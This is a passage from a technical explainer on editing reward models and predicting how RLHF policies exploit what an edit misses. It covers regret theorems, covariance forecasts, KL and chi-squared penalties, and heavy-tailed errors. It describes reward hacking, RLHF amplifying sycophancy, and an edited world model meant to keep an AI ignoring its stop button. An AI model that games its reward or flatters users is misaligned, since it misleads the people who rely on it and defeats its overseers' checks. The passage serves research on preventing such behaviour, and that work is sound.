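The result depends heavily on which policies are assumed to be available. If a policy could only give one fixed response to the prompt, a correct ranking would be enough. The condition also covers every possible change of policy, including changes that training would never make. Optimisation with a KL penalty follows one particular path from the reference policy. When the proxy ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, lowering $\beta$ along that path always shifts probability towards responses with higher true reward, so the average true reward never falls. An edit can therefore be good enough for a given training procedure without making the proxy safe under every change of policy. The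 edit that missed B does not meet even this weaker standard, because it leaves a bad response ranked above the ordinary ones.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on a test set. In the three-behaviour example, let the true reward be 1 for ordinary answers and 0 for both exploits. Before the edit, the average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.033 points. The edit, which sets A to 0, cuts this error by 91%, to 0.003. But at $\beta = 0.25$, the optimised policy's true reward rises only from 0.03 to 0.25.

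Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied this mismatch in general. They measure a policy by its regret, the true reward it loses relative to the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. The edited policy in the example has a regret of 0.75. They set two limits, one on the reward model's average error over a data distribution and one on regret. They call the distribution safe if every reward model within the error limit leads to an optimised policy within the regret limit.

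In their analysis, if the data distribution gives some probability to every possible action in every situation, a strict enough limit on the reward model's average error guarantees safety, because a large error in any one case would push the average over the limit. However, the limit shrinks with the probability of the rarest case. A language model has so many rare responses that developers could never train or test a reward model to that standard.

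If the error limit is fixed in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. Fluri and colleagues show that a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy keeps to behaviour that the data barely cover. A reward model can then match the true reward everywhere else and give that behaviour a very high score, with little effect on its average error. Their example is a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the training data. The reward model could favour harmful answers in that style and still be almost perfectly accurate on the data.

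With enough of these styles, no distribution is safe. Suppose 1,000 bad policies each have their own style, with no overlap between styles. However the developers divide their data, at least one style gets no more than 0.1% of it. If the error limit stays the same, collecting more examples of one style only moves the gap to another style.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a KL penalty does not solve this problem in general. Their result covers standard RLHF, where the reward model is trained on comparisons between the reference policy's own responses. They assume that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, and that each prompt has at least one response that is both bad and sufficiently improbable. They expect real language models to meet these conditions, because such models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

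The three-behaviour example shows why rarity does not protect the policy. If B has a reference probability of 0.001, then at $\beta = 1$ it needs a score of 7.9 to become as common as ordinary answers, which adds about 0.008 to the average error. If its probability is one in a million, it needs a score of 14.8 but adds only about 0.000015. The score needed grows with the logarithm of B's rarity, while B's weight in the average shrinks in proportion to its probability, so a rarer bad response can take over while adding less to the average error.

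These theorems are about the worst case. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model within the error limit leads to a bad policy, and Fluri and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce such a model. Neural networks often do much better than worst-case analysis suggests. For these reasons, they describe their results as weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. They also found an exact test of whether a distribution is safe when there is no penalty, but it requires knowing the true reward and so is practical only in small artificial examples.

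The theorems also apply to an edited reward model, with the audit distribution in place of the training data. A low average error after an edit therefore cannot by itself guarantee a good policy. The theorems don't imply that any particular edit will fail, because that depends on how the reward model scores responses nobody tested.

### Variants the policy cannot reach

Each of the four premises can fail, and an edit may then hold. Training uses only the responses that the policy generates, even if the language model could produce others. If B has a probability of 0.001, a single batch of 512 responses has a 40% chance of containing it. If the probability is one in a billion, a run that generates a million responses has about a 0.1% chance of producing B at all. The trained policy might therefore never produce B, even if the ideal policy would produce almost nothing else.

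This protection can disappear during training, because a policy may reach a rare response in stages. Suppose an exploit combines ten independent features of style, each with a probability of 10%, so that all ten appear together in one in ten billion responses. If each feature raises the score by itself, training can reinforce them separately. Once each has a probability of 90%, all ten appear together in about 35% of responses. An exploit is much harder to reach if the score rises only when all its parts are present. An exploit's initial probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the policy will find it.

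### Optimisation that stops early enough

At $\beta = 1$, the edit that misses B works well, and there is no need to find B at all. For a fixed distance from the reference policy, there is also a limit on how common any rare behaviour can become. If a behaviour's probability rises from $p$ to $q$, the KL divergence must be at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For B to rise from 0.1% to 50%, the divergence must be at least 2.8, however high B scores. If B started at one in a million, the minimum would be 6.2.

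The bound applies to an average over prompts, so a policy can satisfy it while changing a great deal on a few prompts. It also counts all changes to the policy equally, so a limit strict enough to exclude B may exclude improvements too. Gao and colleagues' curves show the same trade-off with unedited reward models, where the gold reward rises before it falls. Weak optimisation is a defence, but it limits what the policy can learn from the reward model in general.

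### An edit that closes every route

The argument fails if the edit also covers the missed cases. Suppose A and B both score 3 because the reward model gives two points for a feature they share. If developers who have never seen B remove those two points to fix A, both exploits get a reward of 1, the same as ordinary answers. The optimised policy is then identical to the reference policy, and the exploits stay at 1.1% of responses for every value of $\beta$.

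*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that the AI itself should make this generalisation. In its example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. If the programmers forbid breaking white vases, the robot breaks a blue one, and the same happens with each new colour they forbid. The post suggests treating these patches as examples from which the robot could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. For reward models, the equivalent would be to train on corrected examples and hope the correction extends to similar cases.

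Commenters disagreed about how much to expect from this. One argued that a competent programmer would start with a more general patch. Another suggested that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and a rule against breaking vases is simpler than one with exceptions for particular colours. A reply pointed out that simplicity helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the data may be that the button press is what matters.

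The same difficulty applies to human preferences. A rule that favours short answers could be simpler than one that favours answers of the right length, and both might fit a set of corrections in which every overlong answer loses. A correction that generalises widely can therefore teach the wrong rule, much as the edits to the reward head could remove quality along with length. A narrow patch avoids that risk but is more likely to miss B.

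To stop a reward model from rewarding a behaviour, editors need to know every feature that leads it to do so. A reward model might favour long answers directly, but also favour headings, repeated summaries and extra examples, all of which make answers longer. If an edit removed only the direct preference for length, the policy could keep writing long answers because these other features would still earn reward.

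### Whether learning undoes an edit

A stronger claim is that learning will undo an edit. A discussion of a related proposal tests this claim, although the proposal edits a world model instead of a reward model. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) suggests making an AI choose its actions using a world model that is deliberately wrong in specific ways. For example, designers could edit the model so that the AI ignores the existence of its own stop button. The AI learns one version of the world model from observation, and an editing step turns it into a second version, which the AI uses to make decisions.

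A commenter on Holtman's forum post about the paper objected that if everything is part of the same reinforcement-learning system, the learned model will compensate for the distortions. Holtman replied that this relies on a misleading intuition that reward maximisation can always get around such changes. To compensate, the learned model would have to acquire errors that exactly cancel the later edit, leaving the edited model correct.

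Holtman argued that this requires an edit that earlier errors can cancel. A learned model could cancel an edit that halves an estimate by doubling the estimate beforehand, but it could not cancel one that replaces the estimate with a fixed value. He argued that it also requires a feedback loop that pushes the model towards those errors without making it contradict past observations. Holtman thought that designers could most easily avoid such a loop by using model-based reinforcement learning, which plans with an explicit world model. He conceded that ruling it out is harder in model-free systems, which learn to act without a world model, and that a deliberate attacker who manipulates the data could defeat the design.

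The reader accepted the main point that if the editing step erases the relevant information in a sensible way, training does not push the learned model to compensate. A designer who found the part of a world model that detects a customer's gender could hold it at a middle value to make the AI's decisions less sensitive to gender.

Holtman's argument partly applies to reward models. Developers normally freeze the reward model while they train a policy on it, so there is no feedback loop that could reverse the edit. But the edit left B's high score unchanged, and the policy can move to B even though the reward model is frozen. So showing that learning won't undo an edit does not show that the edit covers every input the policy can reach.

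A reward model can compensate for an edit if developers continue to train it. Suppose they remove its preference for length and then train it further on comparisons in which people mostly chose longer answers. Restoring the preference reduces the training loss, so this training will tend to bring it back. Keeping the length direction out of the final internal state may not prevent this, because earlier layers can learn to represent length in another direction.

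The reader still had a reservation that also applies to reward models. Networks sometimes spread what they have learned across many parts, which makes it hard to remove by editing one of them. Showing that an edit has reduced gender bias would ultimately require testing how the system behaves. For an edited reward model, that means testing a policy trained on it, at the strength of optimisation the developers intend to use.

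## Forecasting how a policy will respond to an edit

Training a policy on the edited reward is the most direct test of an edit, but few teams can do this for every candidate. Benchmark accuracy is a weak substitute. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites evidence that a reward model's accuracy at ranking responses often correlates poorly with the trained policy's performance. The paper's own measures account for how much each ranking error harms training. They usually correlate better with performance, but sometimes still weakly. Accuracy also doesn't show which behaviours will change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues forecast those changes before training, using only responses from the current policy and the scores that the old and new reward models give them.

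### The covariance forecast

Suppose a developer wants to know how an edit will change some feature of the responses, such as the number of headers. Let $f(x,y)$ be the amount of the feature in response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\Delta r = r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$ be the change that the edit makes to the score. A small training step multiplies the probability of each response by about $1 + \eta\,(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. The average of $f$ for the prompt therefore changes by

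$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\eta\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\,f(x,y) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, r).$$

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to score higher than other responses to the same prompt. A step on the old reward changes the average by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, r_{\text{old}})$ and a step on the new reward changes it by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, r_{\text{new}})$, so the edit makes a difference of $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)$. Over many steps and prompts, the forecast is

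$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big].$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the edit's effect on the average amount of the feature, and $\kappa$ reflects how far training has gone. Early in training, $\kappa$ is roughly the step size times the number of steps. The formula for the optimal policy gives the same covariance with $\kappa = 1/\beta$, so the forecasts at the two stages differ only in size, not direction.

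Take four equally likely responses to one prompt. They have 0, 0, 4 and 4 headers and lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and an edit adds 0, 0, 1 and 1 to their rewards. The average reward change is 0.5, the average number of headers is 2, and the average length is 250. The covariances are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{headers}, \Delta r) = \frac{(-2)(-0.5) + (-2)(-0.5) + (2)(0.5) + (2)(0.5)}{4} = 1,$$

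$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \Delta r) = \frac{(-150)(-0.5) + (-50)(-0.5) + (50)(0.5) + (150)(0.5)}{4} = 50.$$

Length should therefore rise along with headers, although the edit did not target it. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the covariance forecast is 0.1 more headers and 5 more words, and the exact calculation, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\kappa \Delta r}$, gives almost the same result. With $\kappa = 4$, the forecast is 4 more headers and 200 more words, which is impossible because no response has more than 4 headers. The exact calculation gives 1.9 more headers and 96 more words. The covariance forecast is accurate for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

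Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, independently derived the same rule for a whole reward instead of an edit. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, weak optimisation makes it more common if responses that show it score higher on average than those that don't. To test this, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and compared the scores of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

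### Adding up prices

The obvious alternative is to find out how much the reward model pays for each feature and add up the effects. Wang and colleagues define the price of a feature as the average drop in score when they delete it from a response and keep every other character. If an edit changes the price per unit of feature $j$ by $\Delta p_j$, the forecast for feature $k$ is

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(f_k, f_j)\,\Delta p_j.$$

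In the four-response example, the edit adds exactly 0.25 per header, and the covariance between length and headers is 200, so the forecast from fixed feature weights is also 50 for length. Both methods capture the spillover, but they disagree when the change in reward is not a sum of features with fixed weights. Suppose the edit adds 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5 to the four responses instead. The average weight is still 0.25 per header, so the forecast from weights stays at 50 for length. The covariance between length and the actual change in reward is 62.5, because the edit adds more reward per header in the longest response.

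In the reward model that Wang and colleagues used, the effects of formatting on the score were not additive. Deleting headers and bold type lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate effects. Removing one kind of formatting has little effect while the other remains, so the separate effects understate how much formatting as a whole raises the score.

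### The factorial experiment

To compare the two methods, Wang and colleagues needed edits whose content they controlled. They started from six parent policies, all built on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and already trained for 600 steps on the original proxy. A typical response had about 16 headers and bold phrases, and 15 list markers. Of the responses, 39% ended with a summary and 3% with a list of external resources.

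The team changed how many points the reward model gave each of these four features by retraining it on pairs made of a response and a copy without the feature. Each pair had a label giving the probability that the original should win. If the proxy scored the original $\Delta_i$ points above the copy, the label $\sigma(\Delta_i)$ preserved that difference, and $\sigma(\Delta_i + \delta)$ raised it by $\delta$. The team also trained a placebo reward model on the same pairs, using only labels that preserved the differences. Comparing each edited model with the placebo separates the effect of changing the features' scores from the effect of retraining.

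Eight edited models each changed the rewards for several features at once, in a balanced set of combinations known as a fractional factorial design. After a short warm-up on the placebo, each parent trained for 200 steps on each edited model and on the placebo, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, the team sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every parent, computed all the forecasts and wrote down how they would judge the forecasts.

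They set aside two edits under a rule in that plan, because 48% of the responses for one and 30% for the other grew until they hit the length limit. The other six edits and four features gave 24 forecasts of direction, of which 20 were stable, meaning that they had the same sign for all six parents. All 20 were correct after 200 steps.

Prices also predicted 20 directions correctly, but the covariance method better predicted the size of the changes. It explained 82% of the response in headers and bold type, list markers and length, against 50% for prices, on a scale where a forecast of no change scores zero. Almost all of the gap came from length, where covariances explained 84% and prices 7%. Including the two runaway edits would have widened the overall gap to 83% against 15%. Prices did better in one unplanned analysis, by 69% to 38%. That analysis left out length and used a single value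 of $\kappa$ for all four features, which fits the rare resource lists badly.

Wang and colleagues fixed the directions in advance but fitted $\kappa$ to the results, separately for each feature. In a stricter test, they reused those values to forecast the effects of real upgrades, in which training switched from the original proxy to one of three reward models trained on more data. For upgrades from three parents, the forecasts got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the response. In another batch, which used GRPO instead of the original training algorithm, the forecasts got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75%.

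The fitted values of $\kappa$ lay between 41 and 49, less than a quarter of the 200 that the optimal-policy formula implies for $\beta = 0.005$. In 18 further runs, the team raised the reward for formatting at three values of $\beta$. The initial response was about the same at all three. Over 400 steps, it levelled off at 7.4 extra formatting elements for $\beta = 0.0025$ and 3.9 for $\beta = 0.01$, whereas the formula implies a fourfold difference. Training may exert an extra pull towards the starting policy, equivalent to adding about 0.0065 to $\beta$. A later experiment found a smaller pull when the reward for formatting was raised and none when it was cut. Developers who want to forecast the size of a response therefore need a past edit from their own training setup to calibrate $\kappa$.

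### Forecasting rent, and the reversal

The feature in the forecast can be any quantity that developers can compute for each response, including rent, the part of the proxy reward that the gold reward does not match. Using rent is attractive because developers don't need to list the features that a policy might exploit. The table shows the results for the six edits, averaged over the six parents. Extra distance is how much more KL divergence per token the policy accumulated than the policy trained on the placebo. Rent is in standard deviations, but the forecast is an unscaled covariance, so only its sign and order can be compared with the other columns.

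| Price of headers and bold | Price of list markers | Price of summaries | Forecast for rent | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 | Extra distance, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Cut | Raised | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 | −0.001 |
| Raised | Cut | Cut | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.008 |
| Raised | Raised | Raised | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Raised | Raised | Cut | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 | 0.045 |
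| Cut | Cut | Cut | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 | 0.069 |
| Cut | Raised | Cut | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 | 0.091 |

Over steps 20–30, the forecast ranks the edits almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones). By steps 160–200, the correlation is −0.77. The edit in the last row looked best after 30 steps and was worst by the end. Nearly all of the late increase in rent came from a fall in the gold reward, which dropped by 0.22 for that edit, while the original proxy's score changed by at most 0.02 for any of the six.

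A single rank correlation across six edits is weak evidence, but the correlation was positive early and negative late for every parent. The edited reward models also differed in the spread of their scores, which changes the strength of training, so the team repeated the experiment with equal spreads. The correlation went from 1.00 to −0.60. With GRPO it went from 0.89 to −0.83.

Wang and colleagues forecast that all three real upgrades would lower rent and raise the gold reward, with the largest effects for the Qwen reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons and the smallest for a Llama model trained on 20,000. The signs and the order were correct both early in training and at step 200, when rent had fallen by 0.38 with that Qwen model and by 0.14 with the Llama model. Three upgrades would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, so the correct signs are better evidence than the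 order. The upgrades also had larger forecast effects than the factorial edits, some of which had nearly equal forecast effects.

The team also applied the method to 13 patches from the earlier rent study by Wang, Du and colleagues, mostly length penalties and audits, which check some responses against the gold reward. The correlation between forecast and observed rent was 0.91 at step 50, 0.97 at step 100 and 0.99 at step 150. However, the researchers already knew the outcomes when they designed this test. It was also easier in one respect, because audits are designed to lower the reward of responses with high rent, so the method will always forecast that an audit reduces rent. For the gold reward, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51. A patch can reduce rent by holding down the proxy reward without improving the responses, so developers who care about quality should forecast the gold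 reward as well.

### Distance travelled and cuts to a common feature

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal and found that late rent rose most where the policy had moved furthest. The correlation between extra distance and late rent was 0.89 in the main experiment and 0.77 in each of the two repeats. The policy moved furthest after cuts to the reward for headers and bold type, which the parent policies used heavily. When this reward was raised, the response levelled off within about 50 steps, but when it was cut, the policy kept removing headers until step 200, and the change reached two to three times the forecast. None of the real upgrades cut this reward, which may be why their order held.

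The table shows that cutting the price of headers does not fully explain late rent, because the edit with the second-highest late rent raised the prices of both headers and lists and cut only the price of summaries. The features that the team measured do not explain the damage either. Based on changes in formatting, length, summaries and resource lists, average rent should have fallen by 0.011, but it rose by 0.118. Something else about the responses got worse, and the analysis does not identify it.

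A later experiment tested the explanation directly. The researchers raised or cut the reward model's weight on formatting by equal amounts and trained from three parents at three values of $\beta$. The policy moved further after the cut in all nine comparisons, but the gold reward did not consistently fall with distance. It fell further after the cut at only one value of $\beta$, and its correlation with extra distance was −0.35, weaker than the team's criterion of −0.5. The test was not clean, since more than a tenth of the responses reached the length limit in 8 of the 18 edited runs. Still, the evidence that cutting the weight increases distance is much stronger than the evidence that distance lowers quality, so a large KL divergence is a reason to distrust an old forecast but not a measure of harm.

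The incentive an edit creates can change as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance between formatting and the change in reward on responses from step 400. For the edit meant to lower the reward for formatting, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at $\beta = 0.02$. At $\beta = 0.005$ it had changed sign, so the edit now encouraged formatting relative to the placebo. The researchers do not know why.

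The covariance rule can remain accurate throughout a run if the covariance is recalculated at each update. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Soubki, Tan and Cranmer trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with another person's suggested answer in the prompt. Only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model came to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Adding up the covariances from all 100 updates reproduced the measured change to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means that the model always follows the suggestion. But each covariance used the change in probabilities that the update had produced, so the calculation was possible only after training. Soubki and colleagues call it accounting, not forecasting. A forecast of the whole run would also need a theory of how the covariances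 change during training.

### Rare behaviours

A forecast based on samples is weakest for the rare, high-scoring behaviours that optimisation can make common. In the earlier three-behaviour example, the edit that set exploit A's reward to 0 raised the share of the missed exploit B from 9% to 75% at $\beta = 0.25$. The covariance between B and the change in reward is 0.00003 under the reference policy. Multiplying this by $1/\beta = 4$ gives a forecast rise of about 0.01 percentage points. The forecast has the right direction, but the actual rise was more than 5,000 times as large. If B had a probability of one in a million, the 3,200 responses that Wang and colleagues sampled from each parent would almost certainly not include it.

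A forecast can get even the direction of the change wrong. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose 9% of responses flatter the user and score −1, another 1% flatter the user and score 3, and the rest score 0. Flattering responses score −0.6 on average, so weak optimisation reduces flattery, from 10% to 9.3% at $\beta = 5$. Stronger optimisation, at $\beta = 1$, increases it to 21%.

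### What a short trial run can show

A developer who ran a 30-step trial of the six factorial edits would have chosen the one with the most rent at step 200. The covariance forecast would have led to the same choice, because it predicts the early response. For rent, the forecast can therefore replace a short trial with little compute, but it can't replace a long one. It is more useful for formatting and length, where the directions it predicted still held after 200 steps.

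Forecasting saves considerable compute. The 54 runs took about 770 GPU-hours, while all the sampling, scoring and reward-model training for the published experiments took fewer than 100. Wang and colleagues recommend sampling about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them with both reward models, and computing the covariance for every behaviour of interest and for a stronger judge's score. During training, developers should track the KL divergence and repeat the calculation at a checkpoint. Trials need to run longest for edits that cut the reward for something the policy already does a lot, because those edits moved the policy furthest after its early response.

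Nobody has established how long a trial needs to be. The point at which the ranking reversed comes from a single testbed, with a policy of 1.7 billion parameters and features that simple rules can detect and delete. With a larger policy or a different training setup, the ranking might reverse later or sooner.

### Previewing the trained policy

Another approach tries to predict the end of training by combining policies that already exist. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ trained on different rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$. For any response, let $m_k$ be the factor by which training on $r_k$ multiplied its reference probability. If a new reward is the weighted sum $\alpha_1 r_1 + \dots + \alpha_n r_n$, the optimal-policy formula implies

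$$\pi_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \; m_1^{\alpha_1} m_2^{\alpha_2} \cdots m_n^{\alpha_n}.$$

An edit that subtracts a length penalty fits this form if developers have one policy trained on the original reward and another trained on length. In practice, the method approximates the formula by applying it one token at a time. It estimates the weights from a small set of scored responses, so developers can also try it on rewards that are not exact sums of the old ones.

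In tests with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and combinations of learned reward models, the combined policies achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from actual training. For rewards outside the existing set, Hamidieh and colleagues first compute a coverage score, which measures how well the existing policies account for the new reward on held-out responses. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed badly, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. Predictions counted as failing badly if they recovered less than half of the reward gain and were no closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was.

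This method could give developers responses to inspect before they commit to a long run, including ones that a first-order forecast would miss. But Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether it predicts unintended effects. They also warn that a new reward may lead the policy to rare exploits missing from the scored responses, so a prediction can fail even when the coverage score is high.

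## Limiting optimisation and repairing the reward during training

A forecast based on samples can miss a rare exploit, so developers also need safeguards during training. They can limit how far the policy moves, combine several reward models, repair the reward as new failures appear, or check some of the policy's responses against a stronger judge. Researchers have tested how well most of these safeguards limit over-optimisation, but only on unedited reward models, so the results don't show how well the safeguards would protect an edit.

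### Limits on the policy

A KL penalty restricts how much probability the policy can move onto responses that the edit missed, without changing the edited scores. In the three-behaviour example, the penalty at $\beta = 1$ kept bad responses at 1.1%, although the edit had missed exploit B. Early stopping has a similar effect, because a policy that trains for fewer steps usually stays closer to the reference policy.

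Tests of the KL penalty on edited reward models include runs by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at three values of $\beta$. In those runs, how far the policy moved did not reliably predict a loss of quality.

Knowing when to stop training is hard because the proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. Some faults also grow from the start, alongside real improvement. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points on average, from 17.2%. Failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward was the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

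In a version with a different starting policy, successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased from the first checkpoint on, so stopping early could not have kept the improvement without the fault. The policies that learned the fault ended about as far from their starting point in KL divergence as policies trained on rewards that didn't encourage it, so a limit on KL divergence could not have separated the two groups.

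### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can prevent over-optimisation even in principle. They write the proxy reward as the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error has a heavy tail if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

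which means that extreme errors are more common than under any exponential distribution. A normal distribution has a light tail.

Suppose that a response from the reference policy scores above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for any $x \geq 1$. A new policy raises the share of responses that score above some threshold $T$ to $1/T$, without otherwise changing the distribution.

| Threshold $T$ | Share above $T$ before | Share above $T$ after | KL divergence | Gain in average reward |
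|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.37 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.013 | 1.50 |

The gain stays near 1.5 while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the gain at a divergence of 0.013 would be at most 0.14. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily large gain at an arbitrarily small divergence. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true reward is no higher than the reference policy's.

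They also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks, provided that both tails are light, the error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The first theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed $\beta$, the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which may allow the true reward to rise too. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence or adjusts $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a target, because a policy at the cap can still raise the proxy reward by making its errors more extreme.

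To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two unedited open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. The larger model's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These two models seem to have light tails, though a more powerful search might find something worse.

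Light tails are not enough to protect an edit, because the theorem for light-tailed errors also requires the error to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Independence clearly fails when an edit misses a rare exploit, because the remaining large errors are on the bad responses the edit was meant to catch.

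Developers can cap the score to rule out heavy tails. This limits how much a policy gains from one extreme response, but has no effect on a bad response that scores moderately higher than the alternatives. In the three-behaviour example, rewards never exceed 3, yet exploit B still takes over at $\beta = 0.25$.

### A penalty that grows faster with rarity

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

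$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right].$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. For exploit B to rise from 0.1% to 50% of responses, the KL divergence has to reach only 2.8, but the chi-squared divergence has to reach about 249. If B starts at one in a million responses, the required values are 6.2 and about 250,000.

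The chi-squared penalty comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, and assume it is positive. Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

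With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 at a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. To keep the bound as high as possible, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the proxy reward minus $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy.

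In the three-behaviour example, this penalty limits the harm from the edit that missed B. The edited score correlates with the true reward at 0.64. The best policy under the penalty never gives exploit A and gives B 0.4% of the time, so bad responses fall from 1.1% to 0.4%.

The penalty's weight depends on the correlation $r$, which developers have to estimate from a sample. Because the edited score matches the true reward on everything except B, a sample without B would show a perfect correlation, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The guarantee holds only if the developers' estimate of $r$ reflects the cases that the edit missed.

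Small changes in individual actions can add up when a system acts over many steps, so Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy was only slightly more likely than the reference policy to give a little less insulin, but its patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

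The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. Higher values are better.

| Method | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
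| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

In the glucose task, switching the penalty from actions to the occupancy measure made far more difference than switching from KL to chi-squared. Penalties on actions and on the occupancy measure are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, so the last two rows have no separate chatbot figure. In the chatbot task, chi-squared led KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result (−10.24).

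Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight. Developers usually can't observe the true reward, but the chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of weights. None of the proxy rewards they tested had been edited.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

Developers can also make the reward more conservative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) combines several reward models instead of using one. The policy might receive the lowest of their scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement.

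An ensemble of reward models helps with a gap in an edit if at least one member scores the missed behaviour correctly. Taking the lower of two models' scores removes exploit B's lead if the second model gives it 1, but not if that model also gives it 3. If each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating an exploit, all five overrate it one time in 100,000 when their errors are independent, but one time in ten when the error comes from training data they share. Developers may also create a shared error by applying the same edit to every member, because no member then has a correction for whatever the edit missed.

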